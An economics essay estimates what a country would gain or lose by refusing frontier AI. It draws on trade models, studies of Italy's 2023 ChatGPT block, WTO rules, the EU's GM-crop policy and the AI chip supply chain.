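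When every country adopts AI at its projected speed, foreign AI is worth 3 to 4% of income over the decade to Luxembourg and Ireland, and about 1 to 1.5% to countries such as Latvia, Greece, Mexico and Colombia. That is up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in Latin America. But every country in this scenario uses some AI itself, which limits how many sales its firms lose. The figures therefore don't show what a country would gain if it left AI to others and relied on cheaper imports.

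### What happens when one country abstains

The economists tested that conclusion by running the model again for each country in turn, setting that country's own gains from AI to zero while every other country adopted AI as before. Any change in the country's income then had to come through trade.

The median OECD country gains about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, or 0.3% over the decade, well below the roughly 1% suggested earlier by extrapolating from the IMF's half-access scenario. Imports become as cheap as they would if the country adopted AI, but in most countries lost competitiveness cancels almost all of the benefit. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues conclude in their summary of the study for SUERF that countries cannot "free ride" on foreign adoption.

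Ireland gains 0.14 points a year, much more than the median. Luxembourg gains only 0.03, although it is even more open to trade than Ireland, and foreign AI is worth about as much to it. If foreign AI is worth 3 to 4% of income to each country over the decade, Ireland keeps roughly two-fifths of that and Luxembourg less than a tenth. The most likely reason is that the five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and information technology, account for about three quarters of Luxembourg's exports but only about 40% of Ireland's.

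Britain and Israel depend on similar exports, Britain on finance and Israel on information technology. If either were the only country not to adopt AI, lost competitiveness would cost it about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, or 2% of income over the decade. That is about a quarter of the total it would gain by adopting AI along with everyone else.

The study also finds that countries more open to trade generally gain more from foreign AI, even when they abstain from using it. Britain, Israel, Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia gain much less than their openness would suggest.

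Those last three are surprising, because AI does little for the productivity of mining and drilling. They are vulnerable because one country's oil or iron ore is much like another's, so a competitor with slightly lower costs can take their customers. I expect the model overstates this for oil, since Norway can keep selling at the world price as long as that price covers its costs. A lower world price would hurt Norway whether or not it used AI.

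Official statistics miss a lot of trade in services, such as what the French subsidiary of an American software company receives from its head office. The economists therefore checked whether they had underestimated the gains from foreign AI. Correcting for this missing trade matters most for Ireland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. Even with the correction, these countries would get only 4 to 20% of their potential gain from AI if they abstained and relied on trade alone.

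Several assumptions affect these results. The economists say the size of the competitiveness loss depends on how easily buyers switch between countries' products, which matters more when one country abstains than when all adopt. In the model, capital cannot leave a declining industry, which probably overstates the loss over ten years. However, the model has no unemployment, so it omits one of the most painful effects of losing an export industry. It also omits the cost of producing AI, so the estimated gains from adoption do not account for high fees to foreign suppliers.

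Each experiment also has only one country abstaining. If a large group abstained together, their exporters would face fewer rivals with AI and lose less business to each other, but their imports from each other would not get cheaper. The study has no such scenario, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

### Learning from trading partners

A country with little AI but no ban could catch up partly by learning from its suppliers. In a separate exercise, the OECD and Harvard economists let an industry's adoption rise faster if it buys inputs from countries that are ahead:

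extra adoption = strength of learning × sum over suppliers that are ahead of (share of inputs bought there × their lead in adoption)

Nobody has measured the strength of learning for AI, so the economists first used a value from research on patents. With that value, the effect was modest. Mexico gained the most, because it buys a lot from the United States and uses little AI itself.

They then made learning about six times stronger. Mexico's total income gain roughly tripled, the gains of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rose by 40 to 90%, and those of Greece and several Central and Eastern European countries rose by 30 to 40%. But they chose this strength so that adoption in the Latin American countries would rise as much as in the slowest EU countries. The tripling therefore shows how much Mexico would gain if it caught up that far, but is not evidence that trade would make it do so.

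### The WTO's larger totals

The WTO estimates that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040 and world trade by 34 to 37%. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the technical version, puts the best case for GDP at 13.2% over fifteen years.

The model has four scenarios. In "technology divergence", advanced AI mostly helps highly skilled workers, and poorer countries stay as far behind in digital infrastructure as they are now. In "policy catch-up", countries with weak digital infrastructure close half the gap, and simpler AI helps medium-skilled workers most. In "technology catch-up", productivity in AI-assisted tasks also rises part of the way towards that of the best region. In "AI catch-up", countries that are poor at producing AI services get better at it.

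| GDP gain by 2040 | Low-income countries | Middle-income | High-income | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Policy catch-up | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Technology catch-up | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| AI catch-up | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

Low-income countries gain twice as much under technology catch-up as under divergence. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, explain that this is partly because infrastructure improves and partly because the AI is simpler. Simpler AI does more for workers with low and medium skills, who make up more of the workforce in poor countries. The shift to simpler AI slightly reduces the gains of rich countries.

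Part of the difference from the OECD and Harvard study comes from the length of time covered. A gain of 13.7% over fifteen years is about 0.86 points a year, which is within that study's range, so the two models roughly agree for the leading countries.

The WTO economists disagree with the OECD and Harvard economists about less advanced countries. In the WTO economists' technology divergence scenario, middle-income countries still gain about 0.67 points a year, while the OECD and Harvard economists expect Mexico and Colombia to gain around 0.1. They expect only 2 to 10% of firms in such countries to be using AI intensively by 2034. The WTO economists start from Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 points of productivity growth a year and let the benefit vary with digital infrastructure. This probably overstates poor countries' gains if most of their firms are slow to adopt AI.

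The WTO economists also count AI's effect on the cost of trade, which the OECD and Harvard economists leave out. AI can make trade cheaper by filling in customs forms, translating contracts and planning deliveries. In the WTO economists' model, about half of the growth in trade comes from lower trade costs. Bacchetta and colleagues call the projections optimistic, partly because they now expect AI to reduce these costs by more than they previously expected.

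An abstaining country would get some of this benefit, since foreign sellers can use AI on their side of the transaction. When eBay introduced machine translation, the quantity of American exports sold through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5%, according to a study the WTO cites. The buyers needed no AI of their own. The OECD and Harvard figure of 0.03 points may therefore be somewhat too low for a typical abstaining country.

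The WTO's figures also support treating a refusal to build AI separately from a refusal to use it. Net importers of AI services gain 10.7 to 13.0%, not much less than the 13.0 to 13.8% for net exporters. Getting better at producing AI services adds almost nothing to the gains from policy catch-up. The WTO economists say this is because a country can import AI services and because the industry that supplies them is small, at about 2% of world output in 2040. None of the four scenarios includes a country that uses no AI, so even the 7.6% gain for low-income countries is not an estimate of what such a country would gain.

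Some abstaining countries could earn more from their exports because of AI. In the WTO model, growing use of AI raises production of electronic equipment by up to 40% and of electricity by up to 21%. A country that makes memory chips or mines the metals in them could sell more, at better prices, without using AI. The export term in the simple formula would then add to its income. The OECD and Harvard study does not capture this gain because it does not model the production of AI.

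### Call centres and the export channel

Several middle-income countries export call-center services, and chatbots can do much of this work. The WTO says support functions, transcription and translation are increasingly easy to automate. It warns that, without the right policies, this could reduce lower-income countries' export opportunities.

AI could also help these exporters by making service workers in developing countries more productive, as an AI assistant did for the Filipino support agents mentioned earlier. Employers can pass on some of that gain in lower prices, which makes them more competitive abroad. The OECD and Harvard economists expect an adopting country to protect its exports this way, and a country that banned AI would give up that protection.

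Using AI helps a country less when its foreign customers stop buying the service. An American bank that installs its own chatbot may stop paying for foreign customer-service agents, however productive they are. The OECD and Harvard economists mention that companies might bring such work home but leave this possibility out of their model. Their estimate of the export loss is therefore probably too low for a country that sells such services, and some of that loss would occur even if the country used AI.

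## Whether a country can keep AI out while its borders stay open to trade

Opting out here means forbidding everyone in the country to use frontier AI. To estimate what one country would lose by opting out, the OECD and Harvard economists set its gains from AI to zero. A government cannot do that by decree, because it would have to stop people from using AI on foreign servers, AI built into products they already buy, and products made with AI abroad. A ban could probably keep frontier AI out of ministries, banks, hospitals and other organisations that the state already inspects, but keeping it out of the whole economy would mean giving up much of the trade in software and business services.

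### How AI gets past a ban

Residents can reach foreign AI most simply through a website that lets them use a model running abroad. The government can order the AI company to refuse connections from the country's internet addresses, and a company that wants to do business there will usually obey. But a virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's traffic through a server in another country, so the company sees a foreign address.

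Resellers make this easier still. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about "relay services", which offer many models through one interface, often at lower prices. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes a thriving grey market, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves mainland China. (The US order that led Anthropic to suspend two models that month was more thorough, because it stopped the service at the supplier's end.)

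To close this route, a state would have to block VPNs and relays as well as the AI companies. Firms use the same encrypted connections to link their offices and let staff work from home, so a general block would disrupt trade that has nothing to do with AI. Licensing VPNs for business use would limit this disruption, but every licensed firm would have a way around the ban.

An open-weight model can run without an internet connection once somebody has copied it. To keep such models out, the government would have to block the sites that host model weights, search for copies already in the country and control the machines that run them. Inspectors could look for the largest models, which need several expensive data-centre chips, but smaller ones run on ordinary computers. Russia's AI law, in force since September 2026, applies to models with at least 1 billion parameters. Kuteynikov and Popovets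 (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, point out that this includes fairly small models on local hardware. Blocking the hosting sites would also cut developers off from the data and narrower models they get there.

Foreign weights can also enter a country under a domestic name. Yandex, a Russian technology company, built YandexGPT 5 Pro with weights from the Chinese Qwen family. T-Bank and the AI arm of the telecoms group MTS also built their models on Qwen, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. A government that banned foreign AI but exempted national models would have to decide whether models like these count as foreign or national.

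People also receive AI inside software they bought for another purpose. An accounting package gains an assistant in a routine update, or a cloud provider starts using a language model to sort support requests. The customer may not know which model the software uses or where it runs. To keep this AI out, the state would have to make every foreign vendor offer a version without it and check that the vendor had removed it. A vendor might do this for the European Union but might prefer to leave a country of five million people, which would then lose the software along with the AI.

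Work that people abroad have done with AI is the hardest import to stop, because customs officers cannot tell whether a translator, an architect or a lawyer used it. Software gives an idea of how much a ban on such work would cover. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the functions, or self-contained blocks of code, that American programmers contributed to public Python projects. Even then, a country that refused any program with AI-written parts would have had trouble finding software to import.

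A classifier that works well on averages can still be wrong about a single product. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, built one for scientific abstracts, and it flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT. The state could ask exporters to certify that they had used no AI, but honest ones would lose business to those who lied. A strictly enforced rule would end most imports of business services. It would also affect goods, because manufacturers use AI to design parts and plan production.

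Multinational firms can combine these routes. A bank's local branch may log into a system that head office runs abroad, or send a file to colleagues in another country who use AI on it and return the result. Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to get round Anthropic's restrictions on Claude (Chang 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Anthropic was trying to keep these companies out, whereas a supplier that wanted the business would have no reason to help a foreign government enforce its ban. The government would have to cut or inspect a multinational's internal data links, and the firm might respond by moving the work to a country that allowed AI. Ireland and Luxembourg, which depend heavily on foreign firms, could lose a great deal this way.

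Russia considered a ban on foreign models and dropped it. Кодачигов (2026) reports in *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей*, an Izvestia article, that under the final version of the law the government will decide where sensitive sectors must use Russian models. Foreign systems already installed in those sectors can stay until 2032 if their data remain in Russia, and businesses are otherwise free to choose. Russia already controlled its internet tightly and had lost much of its Western trade, so it had less to lose from a ban than most large economies.

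### Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT

Italy in 2023 is still the best-measured case of a country cutting itself off from a leading AI system. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, under threat of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. The next day OpenAI blocked connections from Italian IP addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to training on their data (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). The order covered only one product, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, kept working.

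Economists compared Italians with people in nearby countries before and after the block, a method called difference-in-differences. If Italian output falls by 5% while French output rises by 1%, they attribute a fall of about 6% to the block. This works only if output would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the block.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in place. A year later they replaced those results with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues covered a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025), and Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices.

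| Study | Sample, including comparison group | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 GitHub users | Austria, France | Two working days before, two after | Software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | No significant change in overall output |
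| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Listed firms | Similar European firms | 31 March to 28 April | Firms more exposed to AI did about 9% worse |

The 50% figure is the most striking, but it deserves the least weight. It refers to releases, the finished versions of programs that developers publish for others to install. Only about 2.4% of users in the sample published one on an average day. After the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, but the drop disappeared after two working days. Users without an affiliation showed no clear change, and total activity did not fall.

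In the second version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One explanation is that beginners had been losing time to the chatbot's mistakes. Italian users as a whole did worse at the routine task of closing issues (reported bugs or requests), and the chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by almost a third, from a low base. The overall finding of "no significant change" is less precise than it sounds, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% in the chance of activity to a rise of about 9%.

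Bonabi and colleagues object that a few days are too short to measure productivity, because programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks. They counted new projects, saved changes and proposals to merge code. Italians also used programming languages that were new to them 8.4% less. When ChatGPT returned, code reviews and discussions increased by 9.6%. They found that beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The studies covered different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a beginner might work faster for two days without a distracting chatbot and then get stuck.

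Even a 6.4% fall in programmers' output would be a small loss for a country. If programmers earned 3% of its wages, an invented figure, the loss would be worth about 0.2% of the wage bill. But a broader ban would affect other occupations too, and would take away much better models than those of 2023. All three GitHub studies also cover only public projects, which may differ from companies' private work.

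Many Italians looked for a way round the block. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compare Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. They estimate that the block raised Google's index of VPN searches, which runs from 0 to 100, by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises a user's location, rose by about 9%. Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and many companies forbid such tools on their networks, so the block probably affected people at work more than people at home. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their later estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs and rival models had distorted their own results and concluded that the effect was unlikely to be material.

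The share-price study covers a wider range of industries but is harder to interpret. Bertomeu and colleagues classified firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or improve, then matched Italian firms with European ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Smaller and newer firms suffered most. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9% is a gap between groups of firms, not a national loss.

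It is also far too large to reflect only four weeks' lost work. A firm whose shares trade at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared years of stricter regulation. The exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with that explanation but also with unrelated bad news about the same firms.

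*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Because both groups covered the same companies, bad news about those companies cannot easily explain the difference in the number of forecasts.

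A similar block today would interrupt far more work. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. By early 2026, leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Longer blocks and delayed releases

China and Russia are better test cases than the EU for whether a country can keep AI out, because OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in either country. Google did not launch its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023, months after its release elsewhere, but most Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

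Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT in about 340,000 preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. Their classifier detects words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries were Chinese, and the gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot went on general release. Use was also higher in countries with restrictions when comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, so the gap probably doesn't just reflect the greater need for such a tool among scientists who write in a foreign language.

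Programmers used AI less in countries where access to it was restricted. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 15.4% of Python functions on GitHub from Russia and 11.7% of those from China, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 21.6% in India. The Chinese figure may be misleading because many programmers there use a rival site, Gitee. Both countries also had their own models by then, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the restrictions.

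The two results are compatible. A scientist can polish an abstract with one question from a private laptop, but a programmer needs the tool all day, often on an employer's network. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that restrictions matter more inside firms than for individuals. A country with a ban that individuals can evade could therefore lose much of AI's economic benefit without preventing private use, a poor result for a government worried about, for example, privacy or schoolchildren.

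### What trade agreements allow

A ban can also break promises to trading partners. Under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each government lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In the 1990s, many listed computer and data-processing services and placed no limits on supply from abroad. WTO judges have not settled whether those entries cover chatbots, but a foreign government could argue that they do, since the model processes a customer's data.

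The closest precedent concerns online gambling. The United States prohibited remote betting, and Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted betting companies, complained to the WTO. American negotiators said they had never meant to open gambling to foreigners, but in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the US list of services open to foreign suppliers included it. The Appellate Body also held that a complete ban on supplying a listed service across the border amounts to a quota of zero. It accepted that the United States could restrict betting to protect public morals, but the American defence failed because US law appeared to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races.

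A government that banned AI could defend the ban on grounds of privacy, public order or public morals, all of which the GATS recognises. It would have the best chance of success if it banned domestic AI too. Russia's law would be harder to defend because it may shield Russian-owned developers from foreign competition. A government could also cite national security, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that invoking national security is not enough to justify a trade restriction.

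Different rules apply to goods that contain AI, such as cars and medical scanners. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government may regulate what a product contains, but its rules must serve a legitimate aim and restrict trade no more than necessary. France successfully defended its ban on asbestos products at the WTO in 2001, under related rules, with strong evidence that asbestos causes cancer. Few governments could produce comparable evidence that a car's voice assistant is harmful. The exporting country could also propose a milder measure, such as a label or an off switch. A ban on foreign goods designed with AI but containing none would be even harder to justify, because the goods might be identical to permitted ones.

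Newer digital trade agreements restrict how a country can enforce a ban. Members of the CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, must let businesses send data across borders. They may not require those businesses to use local computing facilities as a condition of operating, or demand the source code of mass-market software before allowing its import or sale. These rules would constrain a member that tried to keep company data away from foreign models or check whether an imported program contained one. The data rules have an exception for legitimate public policy, and the source-code rule does not cover software for critical infrastructure.

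The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada goes further than the CPTPP. Its source-code rule also protects algorithms, although regulators can still ask for code in a specific investigation. Its rule against forced local storage lacks the CPTPP's built-in exception for public policy, so a government has to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

A government that loses a case can keep its ban and accept retaliation. In a dispute over gambling, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold trade benefits worth $21 million a year from the United States. A government can also withdraw its original promise and compensate its partners, as the United States set out to do in that dispute. Or it can stall by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. Trade law can therefore make a ban expensive, and how expensive probably depends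 more on who complains than on the wording of the treaty. A small country that sells most of its exports to the United States would have reason to worry even if it had a good case.

### Europe and genetically modified crops

The EU's policy on genetically modified crops is a useful precedent for refusing a technology that trading partners use. EU farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, largely from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soybeans are genetically modified. Most of these imports become animal feed. EU law requires labels on genetically modified food and feed, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate the feed.

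The EU found it hard to be stricter at the border. In 2009 European ports turned away American soya shipments that contained traces of maize varieties the EU had not approved. Feed importers complained about the cost, and in 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1% in feed.

The policy also led to a trade dispute. Between June 1999 and August 2003 the EU approved no new modified crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approval procedure. It also found that six member states had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could refuse cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

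This precedent fits a refusal to build AI better than a refusal to use it. European crop farmers gave up the seeds, but livestock farmers still got the cheap feed. A country that banned the use of AI would also give up the benefits of using AI built abroad.

Enforcement would also be much harder for AI. Soya arrives by ship, and a laboratory can detect modified DNA in it. A report that a foreign consultant wrote with AI has no such marker and never passes through a port. Modified seeds also matter mainly to farming, and for decades most of them offered the same two traits, resistance to insects and tolerance of weedkiller, so a European grower who went without them gave up a fairly steady advantage. AI affects most office work and improves every few months, so the disadvantage of refusing it could keep growing.

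Europe's size also helped. Some Brazilian suppliers kept unmodified soya separate because European buyers would pay extra for it. A small country that asked software companies for a version without AI would be offering them far less business.

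## Supply chains and the cost of a world divided into technology blocs

A country that does not use frontier AI can still earn from it by selling AI companies the minerals, machines, chips or electricity they need. Opting out of this supply chain means refusing to host data centres or, more drastically, no longer supplying parts for them. The cost depends on the country's place in the chain and on whether its customers and suppliers still trade freely with each other.

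### Who earns from each stage

The supply chain for AI chips starts with minerals. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that Australia, Canada and the United States have large reserves of many of them, but China dominates the processing. Chipmakers then need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and it buys their mirrors in Germany. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

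| Stage | Countries that earn most from it |
|---|---|
| Minerals | China (processing); Australia, Canada and the United States (reserves) |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Chip design | United States |
| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Memory | South Korea, United States |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, with Malaysia, Thailand and Mexico |
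| Turbines and grid equipment | United States, Germany, Japan, China |
| Data centres | United States, China, and increasingly the Gulf |
| Models and AI services | United States, China |

Export income from hardware is very unevenly spread. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, while the United States and China took more than 75% of net imports in 2025, according to the IMF's October 2026 outlook, as reported in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Much of what American companies spend on AI therefore becomes income in Asia. VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026) likewise reports that technology investment adds to US growth, but a sizeable portion leaks abroad through imports.

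The effect on the exporters is already large. The four biggest, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points (Axios, *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*, 2026). The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% this year. Some of the money also reaches nearby manufacturing hubs and raw material exporters, according to the same IMF outlook (김, *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*, 2026).

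At the other end of the chain, more countries can take part. Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, observes that frontier research, compute and investment have become more concentrated in a few places, while the user-facing layer has spread out. A firm almost anywhere can build a legal or medical application on somebody else's model. Because entry is easy, no country gets much bargaining power from this stage.

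### What a country loses by leaving a stage

If a country closed its chip industry, it would not lose the industry's whole income, because the workers and some of the capital would eventually earn something elsewhere:

loss from leaving = income from the stage − what the same workers and capital would earn in other work

In an invented example, a country has an income of 100, of which 10 comes from memory chips. If the workers and capital that make the chips could earn 7 in other industries, leaving the chip industry would cost the country 3. If AI demand raised chip prices until the same factories brought in 15, leaving would cost 8, because the extra 5 comes from scarcity and the workers and capital could not earn it elsewhere.

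The second case is closer to the present. The IMF attributes the rapid growth of AI hardware trade, as a share of world GDP, to higher prices rather than larger volumes. It expects South Korea's current-account surplus, roughly what a country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad, to rise from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. The increase suggests that Korea has much more at stake than the 3% of income that the IMF's high scenario implied a country like Italy would lose by not using AI. It doesn't measure what Korea would lose by leaving, however, because the surplus includes everything else Korea trades.

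They may not stay that large. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3% in 2027 and warns that AI investment could fall sharply if profits disappoint. If a government left the industry at the peak of the boom, some of the income it gave up would have disappeared anyway.

A country with no role in the supply chain has nothing to withdraw from, but that doesn't make it safer. According to the IMF, energy importers with little connection to the technology industry are having the hardest year, with more expensive imports, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The war in the Middle East explains much of this, so the figure does not measure what countries lose by missing out on AI.

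A country that leaves also loses bargaining power. In a cut-off like that of June 2026, a country that supplies lithography machines or memory could threaten to withhold them, while a country without a chokepoint could only ask for access. Leicht argues that as AI becomes more capable, the inputs it still depends on become more valuable, and that middle powers should specialise in these bottlenecks, with the Netherlands focusing on chip equipment, Japan and South Korea on robotics, and Germany on industrial capacity. They could then trade what they supply for guaranteed access to models and compute. He advises them to negotiate early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

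Leicht argues that comparative advantage makes it far from certain that the United States and China will use AI to build these industries for themselves, since even a country that is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best. This is a good reason to expect that Germany will still have something to sell, but a weaker reason to expect it to have leverage, because even the cheapest supplier can be easy to replace.

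Leverage is also hard to use. Dutch lithography machines contain American technology, so Washington can threaten ASML in return, and any country that withholds a vital part gives its customers a reason to develop another source. Announcing a departure would also make customers start looking for other suppliers at once, so the country could lose its bargaining power years before it lost the income.

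A domestic ban on using AI would not directly end these exports. But chipmakers use AI to design circuits and find defects, so they would become less competitive, as other exporters would. A government could exempt its exporters, but that would be a large exception to the ban.

### Refusing or delaying data centres

Countries that supply AI hardware do not necessarily host large AI clusters. South Korea earns more from AI hardware than almost any other country, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it with Australia and Italy among the American allies that have no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute.

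To estimate what slow construction costs, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. They include the costs of the building, chips, electricity, staff and taxes, and assume that the owner initially rents out each Nvidia GB200 chip for about $10 an hour, keeps 70% of capacity in use and replaces the chips every four years. In the United States, the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life.

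| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Speed therefore matters more than cheap power. A project takes about 22 months from its start to its first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, which comes last in the ranking. An extra year's delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The estimate for the Emirates does not account for the war, in which Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026.

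The $550 million is mostly the cost of receiving the same profits a year later. The model discounts future money at a real rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, delaying a $10 billion project by one year lowers its value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is almost exactly the loss in the table. As an estimate of the cost of opting out, the figure would be too low if the owner also lost customers to a faster rival during the delay.

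The loss also falls on the owner rather than the host country. About 80% of the upfront spending goes on computing equipment, which nearly every host has to import. Electricity, the most obvious local purchase, costs less than 5% of revenue in the American baseline. Revenue is nearly $200 million a month when the site first runs at full capacity, so the power company gets less than $120 million a year. The host country also gains tax revenue and some wages, but governments often waive part of the tax. India's twenty-year tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single site of this size.

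Refusing one data centre costs a rich country very little. Even the owner's entire $550 million would be about a hundredth of 1% of a year's output in an economy the size of Germany's. A national refusal could cost much more. The IMF estimates that AI investment adds around 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in the Emirates, according to Xinhua's *IMF highlights AI-driven growth potential in Middle East, Central Asia* (2026). Most countries would give up less, because the Emirates are an extreme case of a small, rich economy building on a huge scale.

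Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on control. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a company that has sunk billions into a local site more easily than one that serves its residents from another continent. They also think hosting could ease the problem Leicht raised earlier, in which a country loses jobs to AI but cannot easily tax the foreign developers. They even compare hosts with OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think that a single-digit share of world compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off.

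The comparison with oil overstates the hosts' leverage. An oil exporter owns its oil, whereas a host depends on foreign chips and, as the Carnegie researchers acknowledge, on the provider's updates to keep its models competitive. A host that seized or switched off a data centre could do real damage once, but it would be left with equipment that loses value every year and would struggle to attract another investor.

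A country that waits can probably still find investors later, as long as power remains scarce. One Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie team that anyone with power for AI chips will find demand, whatever the electricity costs. If the supply of power catches up with demand, a country that waited will have to offer investors better terms.

### What fragmentation costs in general

All these calculations assume that a country can sell to whoever wants to buy, which would no longer be true if the world economy fragmented. IMF staff published the best-known estimates of the cost in January 2023. Limited fragmentation would lower world output by 0.2% and severe fragmentation by up to 7%, and some countries could lose 8 to 12% if technology divided as well (FXStreet, 2023). The IMF Blog's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* describes the 7% as a long-run loss from trade restrictions,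 worth about $7.4 trillion, or the French and German economies combined.

IMF staff took these numbers from several studies with different assumptions, so the range reflects disagreement between models as well as different degrees of fragmentation. They published the numbers two months after the release of ChatGPT, and by "technology" they meant technology in general. Jaya's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation To Cut Off Upto 7% Of Global GDP* attributes the losses to more expensive imports, smaller markets, and less access to foreign technology and workers, all of which lower productivity.

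The 8 to 12% figure includes the loss of trading partners, and a country that only refused AI would keep most of them, so the figure does not measure the cost of opting out. If other governments did split the world into technology blocs, a country that had adopted AI enthusiastically would also bear much of the cost.

A World Economic Forum report of June 2026 estimates that fragmentation already costs $213 billion to $307 billion a year (Davison, 2026, *Global costs rise as trade and financial fragmentation spread*). That is 0.2 to 0.3% of world output, close to the IMF's old figure for limited fragmentation. In the Forum's severe case, the loss is $6.9 trillion, or 6.4% of world GDP, as TRENDS MENA reports. The two severe estimates are similar, but the Forum's covers finance as well as trade, and neither gives a separate figure for AI.

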